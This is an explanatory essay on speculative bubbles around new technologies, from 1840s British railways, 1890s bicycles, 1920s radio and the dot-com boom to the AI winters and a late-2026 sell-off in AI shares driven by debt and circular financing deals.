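Prices can rise and crash in a similar way without anyone being foolish. *Herding Through Booms and Busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) models investors who don't know how good a new technology is but can see whether others are investing. They reasonably treat those investments as evidence, since the others may know something. If the technology is poor but the first investors' information was too hopeful, the result is a boom followed by a bust.

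Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi go further and argue that the high prices themselves may be reasonable. Part of their argument uses a standard formula for the price of a share whose payments grow for ever,

price = *D* ÷ (*r* − *g*)

where *D* is next year's payment, *r* is the return investors want and *g* is the growth rate. If *D* is $5, *r* is 10% and *g* is 5%, the share is worth $100. Now suppose nobody knows whether growth will be 2% or 8%, and both are equally likely. The share would be worth $62.50 in the first case and $250 in the second, which averages about $156. Average expected growth is still 5%, but uncertainty has raised the price by more than half. If growth turns out to be 2%, the price falls by 60%, and people will say that a bubble has burst.

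But the formula is very sensitive to guesses that nobody can check. If the two possible growth rates are 1% and 9%, the share is worth about $278. Someone who is free to choose the range of growth rates can justify almost any price.

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), Pástor and Veronesi explain how shares can fall even when a technology succeeds. At first, the new technology is a small part of the economy, and an investor who owns a little of it will hardly notice if it fails. If the whole economy adopts it, everyone's income depends on it, so investors can't avoid the risk by owning other things, and they want a higher return for holding shares. Suppose investors expect a share to pay $10 a year forever and want a 5% return, so they value it at $200. Later they expect $12 a year because the technology has done better than expected, but they now want 8%, so the share's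 value falls by a quarter to $150.

On this account, a boom and bust is easy to recognise afterwards but impossible to predict, because nobody knows in advance that the economy will adopt the technology. A useful test of the account is therefore whether people can predict crashes.

### How often steep rises end in a crash

Fama defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and says that nobody has found a reliable way to identify one in advance. Greenwood and colleagues tested this on American industries from 1926 to 2014. They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They counted a crash whenever the shares then fell by 40% or more from any point within the next two years.

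They repeated the exercise with smaller and larger price rises, and with industries in other countries.

| Rise over two years | American cases | Share that crashed | Average return over the next two years, compared with the market | Share that crashed in other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 168 | 20% | +3% | 36% |
| 75% or more | 77 | 36% | +1% | 42% |
| 100% or more | 40 | 53% | 0% | 50% |
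| 125% or more | 21 | 76% | −14% | 53% |
| 150% or more | 15 | 80% | −10% | 67% |

Of the 40 American industries whose prices doubled, 21 then crashed, whereas an industry chosen at random had only a 14% chance of crashing in any two-year period. A doubling in price was therefore a warning of a crash, but it did not help predict average returns. The industries that crashed lost 42% on average over two years, while the other 19 gained 46%. The average return across all 40 was roughly zero, about the same as the whole market's over the same periods. Returns looked worse after the largest rises, but there were so few of these that chance could explain the difference.

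Fama was mostly right about average returns, although crashes were partly predictable. A sceptic who bet against all 40 industries would have made almost nothing, even before paying to borrow the shares. In the industries that crashed, prices first rose another 30% on average and peaked about six months after the warning, which is a long time for a fund to hold a losing bet when its clients are already impatient.

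The exact percentages are uncertain because many of the 40 cases belong to the same few booms, including four from the dot-com years. A higher risk of a crash doesn't prove that investors were irrational.

However, Greenwood and colleagues found other warning signs that are harder to reconcile with Fama's view. Prices were more likely to crash if they had become more volatile, had risen faster towards the end, or had risen most among newer companies. Crashes were also more likely when many companies in the industry had been selling new shares. Several of these signs predicted low average returns as well as crashes, even after the researchers adjusted for having tested many signs.

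Sales growth and trading volume, which investors often watch, were less useful. Fast sales growth did not help to separate the American industries that crashed from those that didn't, so a boom could end badly even when sales were rising every year. Heavy trading was also common in both groups. Scheinkman and Xiong may be right that bubbles cause heavy trading, but booms that last cause it as well.

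How much a crash warning matters depends on who receives it. A young saver who can wait decades may reasonably ignore a 53% chance of a crash if the average return is no worse than the market's. A bank that has lent money against the shares can't ignore it, because the bank loses money if the shares crash and earns no extra interest if they double again.

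## Past technology bubbles and what they left behind

In the 1840s, British investors paid for thousands of miles of railway and mostly lost money, but the country kept the railways. People who defend today's spending on AI often use this example to argue that a bubble can benefit society even if it ruins investors. Other booms left less behind, and one probably delayed the technology it funded.

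### The railway mania of the 1840s

Britain had already been through a railway mania in the 1830s. Share prices collapsed after the first excitement, but Odlyzko (2010) argues in *This time is different* that investors eventually profited. So when enthusiasm returned, people who remembered the 1830s had a reason to ignore the sceptics, who had been wrong the last time.

British railway companies needed Parliament's permission to make landowners sell their land. The country started with about 2,000 miles of line, and Parliament approved another 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Promoters said a new line would cost about £20,000 a mile to build and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. According to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), the lines tended to cost 50% to 100% more than that to build, and most seem to have brought in only £1,000 to £1,500 a mile each year.

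The East Anglian Railway did particularly badly. Its promoters expected to build 87 miles for £764,400 and earn a profit of £58,506 a year, a return of 7.7%. By the end of 1848 the company had spent £1,247,382 on only 68 miles, and even in 1855 its revenue was just £46,694. If running costs were the share of revenue that the promoters had planned for, its profit was about £29,000, a return of 2.4%.

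Many people blamed the losses on fraud, especially by George Hudson, the "Railway King", who stole from his shareholders. Odlyzko thinks fraud was a minor cause. Profits also plummeted at well-run railways, and construction costs stayed high after the collapse, when investors were much more vigilant. Odlyzko (2010) argues in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that investors could have predicted the losses, because trustworthy figures showed there wouldn't be enough demand.

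The press mostly encouraged railway investors. In autumn 1845 Britain had over two dozen railway periodicals, two of them daily. Even the most respected one printed paid promotion as if its own staff had written it, which became public when the editor sued a customer over an unpaid bill of £12.50. Investors still read Charles Mackay's *Extraordinary Popular Delusions and the Madness of Crowds* as a warning about bubbles. But Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, reports that in October 1845 Mackay, then a newspaper editor in Glasgow, assured readers that the foundation of the railway boom was "broad and secure".

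Almost all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. They paid in instalments, so someone might put down £1 for a £20 share and pay the rest when the company called for it. A person who had put down £100 could owe another £1,900. Partly because of these instalments, investment peaked in 1847, when share prices had been falling for two years. It reached about £44 million, compared with a national government budget of about £50 million.

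An index of railway shares fell by 64% between summer 1845 and the end of 1849. Charlotte Brontë owned shares that rose from an original price of £50 to £120, then fell to £20.

*Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) cites the historian William Quinn, who wrote a history of bubbles with John Turner, as saying that the railway crash had limited effects because banks had stayed out of the boom. Britain still had a financial panic in October 1847. Demands for further payments on railway shares probably contributed to it, but so did a collapse in grain prices. Companies eventually built about half of the 8,000 miles of railway that Parliament had approved.

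### Bicycles and radio

The British bicycle boom of the 1890s began with real improvements, such as the air-filled tyre. Bicycle shares more than tripled in the first five months of 1896, and promoters rushed to sell shares in new companies. One promoter, Ernest Hooley, bought the Dunlop tyre business for £3 million and sold it to the public for £5 million within weeks. By the end of 1898 bicycle shares had lost more than two-thirds of their value, as factories produced more bicycles than people would buy at the old prices. The crash had little effect on the national economy.

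Investors could sell shares short more easily in Britain than in America, which should have helped sceptics hold prices down. Quinn (2019) examines one reason it might not have, which traders call a corner. Suppose a sceptic sells 1,000 borrowed shares in a small bicycle company and the promoters then buy up nearly all the rest. When she has to return the shares, she can buy them only from the promoters, who can charge whatever they like.

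The bicycle boom left behind factories and cheaper bicycles that ordinary workers could afford. Some of the companies switched to other products. Rover, for example, sold shares as a bicycle company in 1896 and later made cars.

American radio shares rose steeply in the 1920s. A share in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the leading radio manufacturer and broadcaster, cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Even counting dividends, the shares didn't recover their 1929 value until the 1960s, by which time RCA made most of its money from television. Investors had been right that radio would become a huge industry. Radio shares were part of a boom across the whole stock market, much of it paid for with borrowed money, so RCA's fall also reflects the Great Depression.

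### The dot-com and telecom boom

Dot-com companies promised that if they grew quickly enough, profits would follow. The toy shop eToys earned $30 million in revenue in 1999, about one day's revenue for its rival Toys "R" Us. Yet at $86 a share, eToys was worth $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, which earned $376 million a year in profit. eToys shut down in March 2001, with its shares at nine cents.

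Many of the people funding these companies were new to venture capital. Goldfarb and Kirsch report in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019) that investors with less than five years' experience in the field made 10% of such investments in the early 1990s and 40% by 2000. The Nasdaq Composite index rose from 1,005 in August 1995 to 5,132 in March 2000, then fell to 1,185 by September 2002, wiping out $4.4 trillion. Adjusted for inflation, the index did not recover until 2018.

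Telecom companies made a more expensive mistake by overestimating the growth of internet traffic. Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest, claimed that traffic was doubling every 100 days. Traffic had grown about that fast for a short time in the mid-1990s, but by the end of the decade it was doubling roughly once a year. Over three years, doubling once a year multiplies traffic by 8, while doubling every 100 days multiplies it by about 2,000. Companies that believed the claim laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed.

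Telecom companies borrowed much of the money they spent during the bubble. WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002, owing about $41 billion, after its managers had used false accounts to hide losses. European phone companies had paid governments about €100 billion for licences to use radio frequencies for 3G mobile phones. Those payments did not directly fund any construction, although governments could spend the money on other things.

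The American recession of 2001 was short and mild, but unemployment kept rising until 2003. Some dot-coms survived, including Amazon, although its shares had fallen by more than 90%. Much of the fibre lay unused for years until video and other services needed it. Companies that bought it from bankrupt owners paid so little that they could offer cheap connections.

| Boom | How far prices rose | How far they fell | Borrowing | Wider economy | What remained in use |
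|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | One line's shares: £50 to £120 | 64% | Little from banks, but large instalments due on shares | Limited damage | About 4,000 miles of line |
| British bicycles, 1890s | More than tripled | Over two-thirds | Little | Hardly affected | Factories and cheaper bicycles |
| American radio, 1920s | RCA: $43 to $568 | RCA: 97% | Heavy, across the whole stock market | Great Depression, mostly for other reasons | Broadcasting and radio sets |
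| Dot-com and telecom, 1995–2002 | Nasdaq: 1,005 to 5,132 | 77% | Light for dot-coms, heavy for telecoms | Mild recession | Fibre, and a few large companies |

### Technologies that had no bubble

Famous crashes are a poor guide to what usually happens after a boom. William Goetzmann studied 42 national stock markets from 1900 to 2014 and, according to PBS's *With market bubbles, what goes up doesn’t always come down*, found that after a market had at least doubled within three years, a crash wiped out the gains only 10% of the time. Greenwood and colleagues found crashes much more often in single industries, but they also counted smaller falls as crashes, and a national market spreads risk over many industries.

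Goldfarb and Kirsch addressed the same problem for technologies. They chose 58 major innovations from a list that other economists had compiled for a different purpose, so the sample wasn't limited to famous crashes. They call a large rise and fall in prices a "boom and bust episode", and count it as a bubble only if many inexperienced investors were also entering the market and people were telling an identifiable story about the technology.

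They found bubbles around some technologies and not others, and argue that four conditions make one more likely:

- Nobody knows how companies will make money from the technology.
- Investors can buy shares in companies that depend almost entirely on it.
- A story persuades many people at once that it will pay.
- Inexperienced investors can easily buy in.

Radio met all four conditions. In the early 1920s department stores ran radio stations to attract shoppers, while RCA broadcast to sell its radio sets, and nobody knew which approach would earn more. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation around insulin, although it saved children's lives. There was little uncertainty about who needed it, and the public couldn't buy shares in its main American manufacturer, Eli Lilly, until decades later. They also found no boom and bust around polyester or the laser.

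The telephone is harder to classify. In 1879, $100 shares in Alexander Graham Bell's company sold for $50. A few months later, after the company had settled with its main competitor, some sold for $600. Only 338 people owned the shares, so the rise may have been a sensible response to good news.

Electric lighting is a closer comparison, because companies sold the same system in two cities. In Cleveland, wealthy local businessmen funded it and mostly kept their shares. In London, small investors could easily buy shares and trade them for two weeks before paying. British electrical companies registered £9 million of capital in the first five months of 1882, and share prices fell sharply in May. Parliament then passed a restrictive law, which the gas companies had encouraged, and London went without electric light into the 1890s while Paris and New York had it. The two cities differed in many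 other ways, but Goldfarb and Kirsch make a good case that access to the market mattered.

However, their definition of a bubble includes stories and inexperienced investors, so it's partly circular to say that bubbles go with both. Their study is more informative about whether the four conditions go with booms and busts in general. They also fixed their theory before testing it on 30 newer technologies, which makes it harder to adjust the theory to fit the results.

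The University of Maryland's press release *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019) claims that the conditions help "in every instance". Goldfarb and Kirsch are more careful, saying that a bubble can form without the conditions or fail to form with them. They also discuss technologies that should have had a bubble but didn't.

More episodes count as bubbles under a looser definition. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* defines a bubble as any rapid rise and fall in the share price of the company behind an innovation, regardless of who was buying. By that standard, 73% of 51 major innovations between 1825 and 2000 had one. Goldfarb and Kirsch would probably call many of these reasonable bets that turned out badly.

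### Whether a crash comes before wide use

The economist Carlota Perez thinks crashes are a regular part of technological revolutions. *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) describes five revolutions since 1771: factories and canals, steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and cars, and information technology. Each begins with an "installation" period, when investors pour money into the new technology, build its infrastructure and eventually cause a frenzy that ends in a crash. In the "deployment" period that follows, the technology spreads through the whole economy and more people benefit. In her account, governments have to reform finance and other institutions before deployment can happen.

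If she is right, a crash in AI shares could signal that the most useful period is about to start. But she has only five cases, and she chose their dates after she knew what had happened.

Britain's railways show how much freedom Perez has in choosing a turning point. Britain had three railway manias, in the 1830s, 1840s and 1860s, and she treats the crash of the 1840s as the turning point. But Britain had only 6,890 miles of railway in 1851, and the network eventually reached about 20,000, so most of the installation came after the crash that should have ended it in her theory. An account that put the turning point in the 1860s could be equally neat.

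The dot-com crash was a better test, because Perez published her theory while it was happening. She treated it as the turning point of the information revolution, but after the 2008 financial crisis she argued that the two crashes were parts of one long turning point. Her theory is hard to disprove if its turning point can be extended by eight years, though she may be right.

Perez can fairly reply that she was describing a tendency in whole economies, not a timetable. Her distinction between building a technology and learning to use it is still helpful, since factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors and would have needed that time whether or not share prices crashed.

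### Why debt makes a bust worse

The crash of 2000 destroyed more paper wealth than American mortgage losses did in 2007 and 2008, but the mortgage losses did far more damage to the economy. *Leveraged Bubbles* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2015) compared housing and share bubbles across 17 countries over 140 years. When borrowing had grown rapidly during a bubble, deeper recessions and slower recoveries tended to follow.

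Equitable Growth's *Debt, equity, and differences among financial bubbles* reports that share bubbles without a credit boom had no statistically detectable effect on recessions. They may still have had an effect, because even 140 years contain only a limited number of bubbles. Share bubbles with a credit boom made recessions worse, and housing bubbles made them worse still. After a housing bubble with a credit boom, economies took an average of five years to recover fully.

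Bank arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose a bank has lent $100 billion, with $90 billion from depositors and $10 billion from its own capital. If borrowers fail to repay $6 billion, the bank still owes its depositors the full $90 billion, so it has only $4 billion of capital left against $94 billion in loans. To get its capital back to 10% of its loans without raising new money, it has to cut its loans to $40 billion. The $6 billion loss has reduced lending by another $54 billion, much of which would have gone to businesses that had nothing to do with the bubble.

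Savers who lose $6 billion on shares don't set off this chain. Shareholders can't demand repayment, so a company that raised its money by selling shares can sometimes survive a few bad years that would bankrupt a company in debt.

Railway investors in the 1840s were somewhere in between. They owed future instalments on their shares rather than bank loans, so they had to find cash just as the shares were losing value.

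### When AI funding collapsed

AI has had its own busts, known as "AI winters", although the first hardly involved the stock market. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, which was roughly a forecast of AGI by 1985. Governments paid for most of the research, hoping for automatic translation and useful robots.

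In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. His 1973 report concluded that AI had not had the impact its researchers had promised. He saw some value in automating particular tasks and in using computers to study the brain, but not in trying to build general-purpose robots.

One of his main objections was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that considers 10 possible actions at each step has to examine 1,000 sequences to plan three steps ahead, but 10 billion to plan ten. Methods that worked on toy problems were therefore useless on real ones.

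The council cut its support, and AI research survived at only a few British universities. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency also reduced funding in the mid-1970s. It was disappointed with some projects, and Congress had told the military to pay only for research with a direct military use.

Funding for artificial intelligence recovered in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One such program chose compatible parts for customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, and reportedly saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. Other companies wanted similar savings. In 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason, and the American and British governments responded with their own programmes.

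Expert systems turned out to be hard to maintain, because each new rule could conflict with thousands of old ones, and they failed on cases the rules didn't cover. Other companies sold special computers for AI, which ran Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used, and often cost tens of thousands of dollars. Around 1987, cheaper general-purpose computers began to run Lisp about as well, and the market for the special machines collapsed. Symbolics, the best-known manufacturer, went public in 1984 and filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

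The first AI winter followed hype without a bubble, because the public had almost no shares to buy. A few officials stopped funding the research, which hurt mainly researchers. Investors could trade some shares during the expert-system boom, but most of the money came from corporate customers and governments, and the industry was tiny compared with the dot-coms.

The AI winters were also better evidence about the technology than a stock market crash usually is. Lighthill examined whether the methods of his time worked, and he was largely right about them. Customers abandoned expert systems partly because they didn't work well enough. But some researchers kept working on neural networks while they were unfashionable, and these networks became the basis of today's AI, so a correct judgement that a technology is failing can be a poor forecast of what it will do forty years later.

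### Whether bubbles pay for themselves

The best argument for bubbles starts with how little of an invention's value its inventor keeps. Harford describes an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating American companies kept 3.7% of the value of new ideas between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to consumers. Because sensible investors count only their own share, they will put too little money into innovation. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth*, suggests that manias may make up for this by directing large sums into new technologies, even though the last investors to buy in do badly.

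Some evidence suggests that bubbles fund companies. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* finds that the companies behind innovations typically raised new money from shareholders during the bubble. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, puts the argument more simply, saying "Bubbles are great" in Thornhill's *AI's double bubble trouble*.

But Nordhaus's figure measures how people share the gains from innovation, not whether a particular investment was worth its cost. Suppose investors spend £100,000 on a third railway between two towns that already have two, and the new line is worth only £20,000 to everyone combined. Passengers get about £19,000 of that, but the country has still wasted £80,000 of labour and iron.

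A railway that disappointed its owners could still have been worth building. A typical line from the mania cost about £35,000 a mile and brought in perhaps £1,250 a mile each year. If running costs took 40% of that, £750 was left, a return of about 2%. The same money in a safe investment paying 3% would have earned £1,050. The line was therefore worth building if passengers and traders gained at least £300 a mile each year beyond what they paid to use it, for example in saved time, and on a busy route they probably did.

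The harder question is what Britain would have built without a mania. Quinn says that many European countries planned their railways centrally, while the bubble left Britain with a very inefficient network that still causes problems. The economic historian Mark Casson has estimated that a well-designed network could have provided a similar service with about a third less track. Casson had the benefit of hindsight, and governments also build bad railways. Still, this suggests that the mania should get credit only for the useful lines that Britain would otherwise have built much later or not at all.

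The people who gain from a bubble are also often not the ones who pay for it. A railway passenger in 1860 got a faster journey partly at the expense of an investor who had lost her savings in 1849 and was never compensated. Economists can still find an overall benefit when they add up the gains and losses.

### Track, fibre and chips

The argument for bubbles depends heavily on how long the assets last. Iron rails wore out fairly quickly, but the tunnels, bridges and embankments, which made up much of the cost, have lasted for well over a century. Fibre can last for decades, and engineers can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. Both can still be useful if demand arrives ten years late.

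AI chips lose their value much faster. Suppose the work a new chip can do with the same electricity doubles every two years. A new chip would then do eight times as much work as a six-year-old one. If both use one kilowatt and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running either for a year costs about $700. A new chip that costs $30,000 and lasts five years therefore costs about $6,700 a year including electricity, or roughly $840 for the work the old chip does.

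So the old chip might still be barely worth using if somebody got it free from a bankrupt owner. If electricity cost 10 cents instead, the new chip would be cheaper. If the data centre can't get any more power, the old chip uses a kilowatt that could do eight times as much work on a new chip, so the owner has a strong reason to throw the old one away. Old chips would hold up better if new ones improve more slowly than this, as they may, but storing them until demand arrives would still be a poor choice.

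Lisp machines are in some ways a closer comparison than railways, since they were also specialised AI hardware and lost most of their value within a few years. But they failed because cheap general-purpose computers matched their performance, whereas today's AI chips mainly compete with newer AI chips.

A data centre's building, cooling system and grid connection can serve several generations of chips, and a new power station could supply a town if the data centre closed. The value of this infrastructure depends on location, because a grid connection in a remote area with no other large customers may be nearly useless without the data centre.

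The boom also pays for things that don't wear out. If a company publishes a trained model, anyone with suitable computers can keep using it after the company goes bankrupt, although newer models may soon be better. Researchers who lose their jobs keep most of what they learned, much as some programmers from failed dot-coms went on to build the next generation of websites.

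## The AI investment boom and the sell-off of late 2026

In 2026 technology companies were spending on AI much faster than they were earning money from it, and they were borrowing more to do so. Their shares kept rising until 6 October, when the Nasdaq Composite, an index weighted towards technology companies, closed at a record. The index had fallen 18% by 20 November but recovered nearly a third of that loss by 4 December, so people could still disagree about whether a bubble had burst.

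### Spending and revenue

Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had capex of about $410 billion in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to Financial Times figures in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). Not all of it is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses.

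A rough calculation shows how much this spending has to earn. Suppose half of the $725 billion buys chips that last five years and half buys buildings and power equipment that last twenty. The chips then lose $72.5 billion in value each year, and the buildings and equipment lose about $18 billion. If investors also want an 8% return, that adds $58 billion. The assets from 2026 alone would therefore have to earn about $149 billion in their first year, after electricity and staff costs.

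OpenAI and Anthropic together seem to have had less revenue than that, although the big four can also use their data centres for advertising and other cloud customers. Most revenue figures for the two companies are leaks, and they are usually "annualised", meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI said in late March that its revenue was $2 billion a month, or $24 billion annualised. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) relayed media reports that the annualised figure had reached about $50 billion by the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal target.

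But in late September, Axios had cited unnamed sources for the figure in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). The $50 billion and $70 billion figures for the end of September can't both be right unless the sources were measuring different things, such as money received and contracts signed. Neither figure comes from published accounts.

Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, but it relies on a single unnamed source. Anthropic is now publicly listed and must publish regular accounts, so outsiders should soon have better figures for it than for OpenAI.

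### The move to debt

In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said that shareholders' money was paying for most of the AI boom. He therefore thought a fall in AI shares would not necessarily spread to the rest of the financial system, according to Realtid's Swedish article *IMF*.

That reassurance quickly became less convincing. Hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest data centres, issued less than 1% of the world's new investment-grade bonds in 2024 and 10% in 2026, according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026). (Rating agencies consider investment-grade bonds relatively safe.) Meanwhile, the hyperscalers' free cash flow, the money left after paying for operations and investment, was falling fast.

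Smaller AI companies tend to have more debt and less profit. Some use private credit, which means borrowing from investment funds instead of banks. The Standard's *BIS says global market AI momentum showing signs of vulnerability* reports that private credit to technology firms of all kinds grew from about $22 billion in 2010 to over $1 trillion in 2025. Frank Smets, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, complained that many AI deals are opaque and keep debt off companies' balance sheets.

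Investors have also borrowed to buy AI shares. In July a hedge fund called Situational Awareness lost money on a few large AI bets made with borrowed money. Its lenders demanded more collateral, and it had to sell, as in Minsky's account of how a boom ends. The market peaked three months later, so one fund's forced sales evidently weren't enough to end the boom.

### One deal, step by step

In circular financing, AI firms and their suppliers invest in one another and buy one another's products. The Hungarian article *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (Világgazdaság, 2026) describes one such deal, which Amazon and OpenAI announced in February 2026.

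Amazon promised to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion, with the rest depending on certain conditions. OpenAI already had a $38 billion contract with AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, and agreed to spend another $100 billion there over eight years. If OpenAI spreads the new purchases evenly, it will pay AWS an extra $12.5 billion a year. Amazon's first $15 billion would cover more than a year of these extra payments, and the full $50 billion would cover four years.

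Amazon doesn't deduct its investment in OpenAI from its profits, because it receives a stake in return, but it counts OpenAI's payments as revenue. For four years, Amazon could therefore in effect get its own money back and report it as sales, which might make demand for its data centres look stronger than it is.

The sales are still real, because AWS has to supply the computing and OpenAI uses it. OpenAI will need to get the other $50 billion from customers or other investors. Amazon gains as both supplier and shareholder if enough customers pay, but otherwise it loses on its stake and may also have data centres that nobody else wants to rent.

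Nvidia is involved in more of these deals than most companies. It owns part of CoreWeave, a company that rents out computers. It also sells CoreWeave chips and has agreed to buy at least $6.3 billion of whatever capacity CoreWeave can't sell to others by April 2032. *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a post on a Korean blog, cites some larger numbers from Nvidia's quarterly filing. Nvidia's stakes in other companies grew from $35.1 billion in late January to $93.9 billion in late July, though some of that is probably due to rising share prices. In August it also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of costs for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio that will use Nvidia chips. Nvidia will have to pay only if OpenAI can't, but it would then also be losing one of its biggest customers.

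### How common circular deals are

Economists at the BIS counted these relationships among 1,246 AI companies from 2021 to 2025. Boursorama's *L'IA se finance à 55% en circuit fermé* reports that 55.2% of the money these companies raised came from other AI companies. The economists classed a deal as circular if the investor also did business with the company it invested in. Only 16.1% of the deals between AI companies were circular, but they made up 46.4% of the value, so circular deals were larger on average than the others. In 64% of the circular relationships, a supplier had invested in its own customer.

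The 46.4% figure overstates how much of the money was circular, because it includes whole funding rounds. If a chip company invests $1 billion in a customer and unrelated investors put in $9 billion in the same round, all $10 billion counts.

Some of these investments are sensible. A chip company can see how fast a customer's use is growing, so it may judge the risk better than a bank. A customer may invest in a supplier to secure memory chips during a shortage. But in a broad sample of American companies, only 3.3% of customer-supplier relationships also involved one company owning part of the other, which suggests that AI is unusual. Lucent and Nortel also set a discouraging precedent when they lent phone companies the money to buy their equipment before the telecom crash.

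Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, summarise an IMF review of 14 large transactions since 2023. Investors, mainly hyperscalers, put about $300 billion of equity into AI firms, alongside $650 billion of debt, and in return secured promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue from services and chip orders. That is roughly $1.50 of promised sales for every dollar of financing, but sales aren't profits, and the firms making the promises are financially weaker than the investors.

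The IMF's main concern is what it calls "wrong-way risk". Suppose a chip company expects to make $20 billion in sales to a customer and also holds $10 billion of the customer's shares. If the customer fails, the chip company loses both the sales and the investment. If it had invested the $10 billion in a supermarket chain instead, it would probably have lost only the sales.

A handful of firms hold most of the financing in the 14 deals in the IMF's review, and the review can't show how typical they are. In April, the IMF judged that a slowdown in AI investment would have only a modest effect on financial stability, but by October it named an AI-driven correction as one of the three main risks.

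### From the record to the brink of a bear market

On 6 October the Nasdaq Composite closed at 27,599.79, according to Associated Press figures in La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 10/6/2026* (2026). Nvidia was worth nearly $6 trillion. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026) reports that an analyst at the bank UBS said fewer companies were driving the gains but still believed strongly in AI's growth.

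The first very bad day was 5 November, when the Nasdaq fell 5%, its largest fall in 19 months. Shares in companies that supply data centres fell much further. Katie Martin of the Financial Times reported that the memory company Sandisk lost 22% and the chipmaker Micron 17%. Martin had seen two smaller scares in the previous few weeks.

Anthropic went public during the sell-off. According to CNBC figures in UA.News' *US Nasdaq loses yearly gains amid AI stock sell-off* (2026), its shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, briefly reached $115.10 and closed at $97.17. Investors who bought at the start of trading were down 13% by the close, while those who bought in the initial sale had a paper profit of 17%, which implies an initial price of about $83. The following week the shares briefly fell below $83.

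On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's debut, the Nasdaq fell another 5.3%. La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/20/2026* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 also entered a correction, a fall of 10% or more from a recent peak. About half of the Nasdaq's losses since its record high came in that week.

By Monday 23 November, Nvidia's shares had been falling for days. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive earlier in the month, and CNBC cited a Reuters report that American regulators were examining the company's accounting. That Monday, Nvidia's board unexpectedly reinstated Huang, and the Nasdaq-100 rose by nearly 7%.

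On 25 November the Nasdaq-100 briefly stood 20% below its record close, the usual threshold for a bear market, according to The Korea Times' *Nasdaq, S&P 500 ease, but off lows of the day* (2026). Bargain hunters then began buying. WSOC-TV's *Wall Street recovers most early losses as pullback in AI stocks eases* reports that Nvidia, which had been down more than 9%, closed down 3.9%, and the Nasdaq Composite closed down only 0.6%. On 27 November the S&P 500 finished its best week since April 2025, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/27/2026* (2026).

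Stocks fell sharply again on 4 December. Nvidia fell 7.8% after news that it would probably file its quarterly report late, and Oracle, which rents computing power to OpenAI, fell 9.5%, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Anthropic rose 4.1%.

| Close | Nasdaq Composite | Below its record | S&P 500 | Below its record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
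| 6 October | 27,599.79 | 0% | 7,818.93 | 0% |
| 20 November | 22,617.73 | 18.1% | 6,910.39 | 11.6% |
| 25 November | 23,585.80 | 14.5% | 7,182.78 | 8.1% |
| 27 November | 24,129.50 | 12.6% | 7,297.49 | 6.7% |
| 4 December | 24,186.78 | 12.4% | 7,297.07 | 6.7% |

### Why shares fell

Many accounts of the fall mention interest rates. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, was likely to raise its main rate in December to fight inflation, and higher rates make profits far in the future worth less today. But on the day stocks hit their record, investors already expected that increase, according to Khaleej Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq hit record highs as Treasury yields stall, oil slips* (2026).

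Long-term interest rates also moved in the wrong direction to explain the fall in share prices. The American government's ten-year borrowing rate fell from about 5.28% on 6 October to 4.85% on 25 November, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Close Mixed Following Early Sell-Off* (2026). At 5.28%, $100 of profit due in twenty years is worth about $36 today, and at 4.85% it is worth about $39, so this change alone should have made shares in a company with distant profits more valuable. The sell-off may itself have caused part of the drop in rates, as investors moved their money into government bonds. AI companies could still have faced higher borrowing costs if lenders had come to see them as riskier.

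The war in Iran also fits the timing badly, since shares reached their record more than seven months after it began. Oil prices did affect some days of trading. On 20 October, for example, the broader market recovered its morning losses as oil eased from nearly $112 a barrel to below $109, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 10/20/2026* (2026). But oil fell below $100 after the midterm elections and was under $92 by 4 December, so most of the fall in AI shares came while oil was cheaper than it had been in October.

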